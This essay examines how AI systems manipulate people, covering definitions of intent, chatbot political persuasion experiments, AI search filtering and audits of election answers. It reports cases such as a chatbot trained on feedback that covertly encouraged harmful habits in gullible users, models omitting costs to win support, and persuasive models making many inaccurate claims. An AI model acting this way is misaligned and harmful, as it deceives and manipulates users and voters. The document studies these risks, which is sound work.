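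Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish a pattern from an accident, and one way to look for a pattern is to change the circumstances. For example, an auditor could give a recommender that promotes angry posts some test users who click less when they are angry, and see whether it stops showing them those posts. Williams and colleagues did something similar with a chatbot that talked to simulated users about their problems. Only some of these users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when they were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints that they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice, a pattern that random error would not produce.

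An auditor can also read the reasoning that some models write down before they reply. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour, compares these notes with the model's reply and flags cases where the notes settle on a goal but the reply claims neutrality. Notes that show no plan to manipulate are only weak evidence that a model is not manipulating. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private place to reason, some of the notes looked like strategy, but the most striking result was how strongly the reasoning tended to justify whatever training had rewarded.

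**Covertness.** An influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. In the booking case, the influence is clearly covert because the user can't see that the tool failed. Users of the recommender know that something ranks their posts, but probably don't know that it has learned to influence them through anger. Researchers could ask users whether they are aware of the influence, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt a yes. Researchers could instead test how well users predict what the system will do. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that it misses guilt trips, which are often open.

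The usual test for harm compares how a person fares with how they would have fared without the system's action. The traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket is clearly worse off. For the recommender, someone must first choose a baseline, which could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and that choice partly decides the answer. People's politics also shift over the years anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but a platform that earns money from users' time has a reason not to ask.

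A program that chooses maths exercises for pupils has an incentive to change what they believe, and it has to act on that incentive to be useful. So the first two questions, whether a system has such an incentive and whether it acts on it, can't identify manipulation without the others. Carroll and colleagues are undecided about whether a definition should include intent. Including it would require measuring intent, and there is no agreed way to do that. Without it, the definition also covers a system that did something covert and harmful once, by chance, while trying out different actions.

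### Intent as the reason for a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test of intention that doesn't depend on the system having a mind. Alice waters her plants but wouldn't if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still do it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

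In symbols, let *a* be the action taken, *a′* an alternative, *o* an outcome of *a*, and E the expected reward. The agent intended *o* if there is some *a′* for which

E(*a*) ≤ E(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed).

Ward and colleagues add a condition for agents with several reasons, which may need several outcomes guaranteed at once. The guarantee must include only outcomes that cannot be dropped, which excludes side effects.

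Suppose a model can send the voter one of two replies about the transport tax. The full reply gives the benefits and the £300 cost to her, and the favourable reply gives only the benefits. The model scores 1 point if she decides to support the tax and 0.2 points if its reply mentions the cost. She will support the tax unless she learns the cost. The favourable reply therefore scores 1 and the full reply 0.2, so the model sends the favourable one. The table shows the scores when different outcomes are guaranteed regardless of the reply.

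| Reply | Nothing guaranteed | She supports the tax | She doesn't notice the cost | She finishes reading quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Favourable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If her support were certain, the full reply would score higher, so winning her support was a reason for the model's choice. The model also intended to keep her unaware of the cost, as a means to her support. If she were certain to skim past the figure, she would support the tax even after the full reply, which would then score higher. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) likewise requires that whoever intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it. The favourable reply is also shorter, but saving her time was a side effect, because the model would choose the same reply even if she were certain to finish quickly either way.

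Another model might leave out the cost merely because post-training made favourable answers about public transport a habit. It would send the same reply even if her support were already certain, so by this test it did not intend to win her over, although she read the same words as in the first case. A regulator with only the transcript couldn't tell the two models apart, but one who could rerun them under changed conditions might be able to.

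Ward and colleagues tried such reruns on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana". When a user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, and when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. Another trial was less clear. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably revealed what the text was about, or made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. A naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but a prompt change meant to guarantee one outcome can easily change something else.

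The test also attributes intentions to very simple systems. By this standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room if it would switch off the heating when the room would be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. Intent also does not separate manipulation from good service. In their example, a recommender intends a user to keep watching whether it matches her taste or shows her addictive videos. In the voter example, the sign of manipulation is that the model also intended her not to notice the cost.

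So premise 2 is false for some systems if "intention" has this functional sense. A defender of the argument can return to the demanding sense, but premise 1 must then use that sense too, and it is less obvious that manipulation requires a mind.

### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated. He suggests that if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, whatever was wrong with Othello's belief about Desdemona would still be wrong with it. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, his story would be tragic, but he wouldn't have been manipulated. Klenk concludes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that technology can be the source of the injustice without having any intentions. However, the cyborg example supports this conclusion less than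 it seems to, because the cyborg presumably still plants the handkerchief in order to make Othello jealous, and so has a functional intention even without a human mind.

The carelessness account can also do without intentions if it is based on what a method of influence is for, not what the influencer had in mind. The philosophers who devised the Instagram example take a similar route on a Cardiff University blog. They set two conditions for manipulation: the behaviour must influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and its tendency to do so must be part of the reason why it exists. They add the second condition because of cases like Daniel's. Three months sober, he sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger bypassed his reason but did not manipulate him, because the effect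 on Daniel is no part of why the stranger looks that way. The Instagram algorithm does meet the second condition, because it shows extreme videos partly for their tendency to keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

This covers both cases without reference to anyone's intentions, but it may still be too broad. Few people would call a baby's cry manipulation, even though it gets parents out of bed before they have deliberated, and babies presumably cry as they do partly because it works.

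### Redefining the word for a purpose

Some philosophers think that a definition should also be judged by what people need it for, an approach known as conceptual engineering. A definition that matches ordinary speech is of little use to an auditor who cannot tell whether it applies. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, takes this approach to deception. Its auditors have a transcript and a set of reference facts, neither of which shows what a system intended. The method therefore defines deception as material misrepresentation, meaning a statement that conflicts with the facts or claims more certainty than they support. By this definition the booking chatbot deceived its users, whatever went on inside it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. This definition suits experiments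 because researchers can give a chatbot such an objective themselves, and so know that it is there.

Critics object that this makes the words cover almost any influence. Under ASSERT's definition, a chatbot that confidently quotes last year's bus timetable would be deceiving people, just like one that hides a failed booking. Carroll and colleagues mention an earlier definition of manipulation by AI whose own creators feared it might include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Carroll and colleagues also reject proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, which would make the maths program manipulative. If "manipulation" covers all of these, calling a system manipulative no longer tells anyone whether something is wrong with it.

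An auditor can reply that a technical term only has to pick out cases worth investigating. That is reasonable within an audit, but the public will hear "deceptive" as an accusation, and "misrepresentation" would pick out the same cases with less confusion. For manipulation, a better compromise is to keep a weaker version of premise 1, in which the influence must bypass people's judgement and the system must produce it because it works on them. A functional test or a record of training can help to show that the second condition is met. This version excludes the old timetable and the maths program but includes the booking chatbot and the Instagram algorithm, though neither needed anyone to plan the result.

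### When everyone denies intent

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval, and a local newspaper puts it on its website before the transport vote. Supporters of the tax give a thumbs up to answers they like, and the chatbot learns to leave out the cost when a reader seems to favour the tax. The developer says it only wanted satisfied users, the newspaper says it asked for neutral information, and the users say they only pressed a button, and all of them may be telling the truth. Gervais and Nay (2026) warn in *The Phantom Agent* that responsibility can disappear in this way, with each person using the system's autonomy as an excuse.

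*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other possible sources for the missing intention: the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or foreseeable effects. The first three don't help much here. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' test to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason the algorithm is structured as it is. This covers a developer who built a chatbot to win votes, but not one who built it to please people and got one-sided answers as a by-product.

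Foreseeable effects are a more promising basis for liability. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that if liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with an AI program. They propose two remedies that courts already use in other areas. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intentions and require reasonable care from the people who design and use the program. The EU's AI Act goes some way in this direction by covering manipulative systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. In Ayres and Balkin's view, courts consider what a human speaker actually had in mind partly to protect freedom, because people who fear being sued for an honest mistake may keep quiet. A program has no such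 freedom to protect, but the newspaper does, and it might respond to strict duties by blocking every question about the vote.

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose while holding people responsible for it. Courts would consider how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it is used. To show that AI agents can be persistent, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a piece of server software in fifty trials and introduced faults such as missing files and refused permissions. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. Since the experimenters had set the goal, the trials show how faithfully an agent pursues an instruction but provide little evidence about aims that nobody gave it.

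Gervais and Nay find support in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on the ground that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. By their account, the court asked whether the company should have foreseen that users would become emotionally dependent, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether the company was liable.

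On this approach, the developer in the tax example answers for training on approval and for what it tested, and the newspaper for using the chatbot during a campaign without adequate checks. The users answer for very little, because they neither asked for one-sided answers nor knew they were teaching the chatbot to give them. The developer can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable, since Williams and colleagues published their results in 2024. It is harder to say what reasonable care requires. The researchers used other models to filter bad conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others, and the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A court would also have to decide what a fair answer about the tax must include, because a voter may be perfectly satisfied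 with an answer that leaves out the £300.

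## How far conversation with AI systems changes political opinions

An answer about the transport tax that leaves out the £300 cost matters politically only if it changes what voters think. Researchers have tested how readily chatbots change people's minds by paying tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with language models instructed to persuade them. In three large sets of experiments published in 2025 and 2026, the chatbots shifted opinions more effectively than skilled human persuaders. They relied mostly on factual claims, a fair number of which were wrong, so it isn't obvious whether this was rational persuasion.

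In the usual design, a participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks with the chatbot and rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. If the first group ends up at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the conversation had an effect of eight percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

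### Post-training, prompts, scale and personalisation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in the UK with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The conversations changed their opinions by an average of 9.4 points.

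Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but their studies were smaller and so more likely to miss a difference of this size.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. Outsiders can't tell which part of OpenAI's post-training made the difference.

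Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for freely available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. People with little money or computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards in the large companies' products. Such a chatbot would also count as intending to change minds under Ward and colleagues' test, because it chooses each reply for its expected effect on the person's opinion.

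The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing (presenting a policy as serving the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (beginning by drawing out the listener's views), were less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

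Personalisation added only 0.4 points, although many people had expected it to be the main danger. Some models received participants' initial opinions and reasons, and others also received details such as age, gender and party, but no method added as much as one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. One possible reason is that people respond to the same message in similar ways. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that microtargeting (tailoring messages to individuals or groups) assumes they respond differently, and researchers dispute how far they do. Another possible reason is that people reveal what matters to them as they talk, so a chatbot can tailor its replies without a profile. In that case, the experiments show only that collecting personal data beforehand adds little.

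### Elections in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about famous politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election. Each participant talked with a chatbot that campaigned for one of the two main candidates and had instructions to be polite and factual. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

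Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for one candidate) to 100 (for the other). In the United States, people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris one. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because they measure the difference between two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared one chatbot with no persuasion.

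The chatbots had more effect on voters who opposed a candidate than on supporters, whose opinion of the candidate could not rise much further. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, reported that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump (Science in Poland, *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*).

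A shift of two or three points may not change any votes. In the journal's review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee noted that a participant could move from 100 to 98 without giving up anything that mattered to her. But some participants changed how they said they would vote. In the United States, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the rival chatbot. In Canada, the equivalent figures were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre.

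The American effect may have been small because people already had settled views of Trump. Before the same election, Lin and colleagues ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without strong views on the measure, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked with one arguing against it. If effects are generally this large on obscure questions, chatbots may sway voters more in local referendums than in presidential races.

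### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system. In three of the four experiments, the conversations were about British policy questions. The best performers among the random laypeople got £10, while the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

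| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
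| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their improvement of one point was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position they were about to hear, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the human groups.

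The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI constrained to about the same response time and message length as a debater. Its effect was 4.2 points lower than that of the unconstrained AI, and no different from that of the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Before deciding, they talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI system about something unrelated. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The canvassers normally work face to face and may be less persuasive in a text chat, where they can't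 use their voices and expressions, so the result may not hold in person. It does show that AI can affect what people do as well as how they fill in opinion scales, at least when very little money is at stake.

### The number of claims

Chatbots may persuade by making many factual claims, which would explain both why fact-based prompts succeeded and why the constrained AI failed. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in each conversation that someone could look up, such as that a tax would pay for a tram line. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers who examined a sample largely agreed with the counts and the ratings. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim.

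The researchers also used machine learning to find the conditions in which a chatbot was most persuasive. Those conversations had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what a participant read:

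| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5.6 | 22.1 | 16.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 | 22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.8 |
| Effect in points | 9.4 | 15.9 | 6.5 |

A participant in one of the most persuasive conversations read about three times as many accurate claims as usual, but seven times as many inaccurate ones. About a third of the extra claims were inaccurate. If each claim adds 0.30 points, the 16.5 extra claims would add about 5 points, most of the 6.5-point difference in effect.

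That calculation assumes each claim causes 0.30 points of persuasion, but the slope of 0.30 is only an association. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and prompting for facts may also change a reply's length, tone and structure. The slope also seems to flatten as claims accumulate. In the 2026 experiments, unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and constrained AI about 12. At 0.30 points each, the extra 25 claims would have added 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2.

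Other evidence from 2026 supports the explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. When the researchers constrained the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

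Lin and colleagues came closer to a direct test by forbidding some chatbots to use facts and evidence. This reduced the gap between the opposing chatbots by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. However, a chatbot that can't cite facts may also have to dodge questions, which could make it less persuasive for other reasons.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. The fact-based prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments had no overall benefit when given to newer models. It made some models slightly more persuasive but GPT-4.1 clearly less so, reducing that model's effect on the share of people who took its side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The prompt therefore does not reliably increase persuasion. Whether the result also counts against the claim-density explanation depends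 on how many claims GPT-4.1 made. If it already used plenty of facts without the prompt, asking for more may have made its replies tedious.

### Is it rational persuasion?

Science Media Centre Spain summarised the two 2025 studies as showing that chatbots owe their power less to psychological manipulation than to an accumulation of fact-based claims. This suggests an argument that such persuasion is legitimate:

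1. The chatbots changed opinions mainly by giving people relevant information.
2. Giving people relevant information and leaving them free to weigh it is rational persuasion.
3. Therefore the chatbots mainly persuaded people rationally.

The experiments support the first premise up to a point, but a claim can change someone's mind without being weighed. A participant who reads 37 claims about a tax may consider each of them, or the long list may happen to include the one that matters to her. Either would be rational persuasion. But she may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The claims would then work like the empty reason that got people to the front of the photocopier queue. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of these happened.

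How long the effects last is an indirect clue to how carefully people thought about what they were told, since opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again months later, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This doesn't suggest that people thought less carefully about what the AI told them, but the evidence is weak because so little of either effect remained.

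Many of the chatbots' claims were false, and the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate. With the fact-based prompt, the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but some claims were still wrong, especially those made by chatbots campaigning for right-leaning candidates. Czarnek suggested that the models reproduce an imbalance in what people share, since US research has found that right-leaning voters share more misleading content.

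More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

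Defenders of the argument can also reply that the falsehoods were not what made the conversations persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both of the 2025 studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, for a given total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate ones was not associated with greater persuasion in any of their experiments.

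This reply shows that a persuader has little to gain from lying as such, but also that false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants in the 2026 experiments were free to weigh what they read, but they had little ability to tell whether it was true. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

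Persuasion can involve an undetected falsehood without being manipulation. A well-meaning friend with bad information, for example, can reason with someone and leave her misinformed. But an operator who knows that three in ten claims are wrong under the most persuasive setting, and chooses it because it is persuasive, is indifferent to the truth. Under Dunstan's version of the trickery account, that indifference is manipulation.

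Thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds, and few people could check them at that speed. The experiments made checking harder than it would be at home, because the software disabled copying and pasting and ended the conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. A chatbot user at home can pause to look something up, as can the reader of a newspaper article containing dozens of claims, but pausing takes some discipline when a fluent reply to every doubt arrives in less than a second.

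Counting false claims doesn't detect one-sided answers that leave out relevant facts. The chatbot that promised buses, trams and cheaper fares would have scored 100% for accuracy on its three checkable claims, even though it left out the £300 cost. In the American experiment, one pro-Trump chatbot described a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets that the owner hasn't sold). An AI fact-checker gave the passage 95 out of 100, but flagged that it stressed the drawbacks and made Trump's approach look better. A campaigner may fairly present one side to people who know that she is campaigning. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a campaigning chatbot, but the voter who asked about the transport tax didn't.

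Chatbots can change political opinions without guilt trips, flattery or false urgency. Developers who test their models by counting manipulative tactics could therefore give a good score to a chatbot that changes people's opinions substantially with selective or inaccurate claims. But a rule against packing a conversation with information would also apply to a good teacher. The two cases differ in whether the claims are true and whether important ones are missing, and a regulator would have to judge both for each political issue.

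### From paid conversations to elections

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the objection in both of their papers that few people would choose to spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a chatbot that disagrees with them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that in a real campaign many messages compete for attention and people can ignore any of them. One referee for the election study also thought that people who sign up to talk with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments.

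The effect of campaigning chatbots on an election depends partly on how many people talk with them. According to Pew's October 2026 survey, roughly 3% of US adults were asking chatbots for suggestions about how to choose a candidate. If the same share had talked with a chatbot campaigning for Harris instead of one campaigning for Trump before the 2024 election, and had responded like the participants in the American experiment, Harris's support among all adults would have been about 0.09 percentage points higher (0.03 × 3.1). With effects as large as those in Canada, it would have been nearly 0.3 points higher. Either shift could decide only a very close election. Both estimates also assume that everyone in the group talks with a chatbot campaigning for the same side, and ordinary assistants are not supposed to campaign.

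Advertising gives another reason for caution about laboratory results. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Yet Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. The comparison isn't exact, because a vote is harder to change than an opinion about college fees. Still, a video that changes many opinions in a survey may have very little effect in a campaign, and the same could be true of a chatbot. The video also achieved two-thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less, which matters to a campaign that struggles to hold people's attention.

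The effects also fade, though not immediately. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the initial change in candidate preference lasted more than a month in the United States, but when they compared the two groups directly, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The longest follow-up, in September 2026, reached participants in the AI-against-humans experiments five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A conversation might therefore affect someone's vote if it takes place the week before an election, but probably not if it took place the previous winter.

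An AI campaigner costs little and can talk with many people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. These reports show that voters can encounter such systems without seeking them out, but not how many votes the conversations change. To measure that, a campaign could randomly choose which voters on its list a chatbot texts, then compare the groups after the election. It would have to include people who never replied, since paid experiments mostly leave them out.

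People who use chatbots every day may also see the same political slant many times, in answers they asked for and have no reason to regard as campaigning. Repetition might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of the arguments and stop listening. Experiments that measure the effect of a single conversation can't show which is more likely.

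## Filtering and nudging: influence through selection, summaries and defaults

The chatbots in these experiments argued for a side. An ordinary assistant mostly answers questions, but it still has to decide what to leave out and what to put first. Filtering is deciding what a person sees, and nudging is deciding how to present it.

Neither filtering nor nudging requires a false statement or an attempt to convince anyone. A voter who hears an argument for a transport tax knows there is something to disagree with and can ask for evidence, but she can't dispute a cost that nobody has mentioned. Suppose an AI search tool answers her question about the tax in two tabs and opens only the one with the arguments for it. This is a nudge, because she can still read the arguments against the tax with one click. If the tool left those arguments out, it would be filtering.

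A strong nudge can work much like a filter, because many people don't look past what they see first. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. This wasn't an experiment, and summaries may appear for searches that a short answer can settle. Still, the summary was probably all that most of these users read on the subject.

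### How an AI answer is made

Suppose the voter asks an AI search tool whether the transport tax is a good idea. Products differ, but the process usually goes roughly like this:

1. The system turns her question into search terms. A search for "transport tax benefits" finds different pages from a search for "transport tax cost per household".
2. A search engine retrieves matching pages and ranks them. It may miss the council's cost estimates if they are in a scanned document, or the local newspaper's report if the paper blocks AI companies from its site. The campaign's own pages are easy to find.
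3. The system chooses a few of these pages for the model to read, and most of them may come from the same side.
4. The model writes a summary. If the pages contain 20 relevant facts and the answer has room for five, there are 15,504 possible selections, all of them true.
5. The model also chooses words. It can call the tax an investment or a levy, and can write "supporters expect" before a forecast or state it as fact.
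6. The product displays the answer with its links, and perhaps with a suggested next question.

Small biases at several steps compound. Suppose there are as many facts in favour of the tax as against it, but retrieval, source choice and summary each keep a favourable fact 1.25 times as often as an unfavourable one. The voter will then see about two favourable facts for every unfavourable one (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), although an auditor who checked any single step might find little wrong.

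### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 of the results. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that named a district, 22% named the wrong one, or about 11% of all guides (0.52 × 0.22). ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district.

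Some of the errors came from the chatbots' choice of sources. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated and had put the county in the wrong district. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. The chatbots typically warned that their guides might contain mistakes or pointed to official tools, but they made the problem worse by often placing this below hundreds of words written in a confident tone.

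Four other audits used different questions and produced very different error rates. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, checked answers to general questions about voting. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers collected in autumn 2025 and winter 2026. The Dewey Square Group studied seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on that study. Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbots' answers about the news, carried out the fourth audit, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported the results.

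| Audit | Wrong or outdated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post (Schaul and Duncan) | Wrong district in about 11% of guides | No district in 48% of guides |
| ISD | 12% of answers | 16% of answers |
| States United Democracy Center | None from ChatGPT or Google's AI in 2026 | 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor |
| Dewey Square Group (Bot Mutiny) | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics | No separate figure |
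| Forum AI (Bloomberg Government) | At least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections | No separate figure |

Forum AI's much-quoted headline figure, that 90% of answers about elections failed, also counts answers with a political bias or poor sources.

Where auditors counted omissions separately, they found more omissions than errors. A chatbot can reduce its errors by answering less. CyberScoop reported that Google's AI had switched to showing only links for election queries, which helps to explain its perfect score in the States United audit. Users are also more likely to notice errors than omissions, because someone who has never heard of a third candidate won't notice that the name is missing from a list. According to Haner, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

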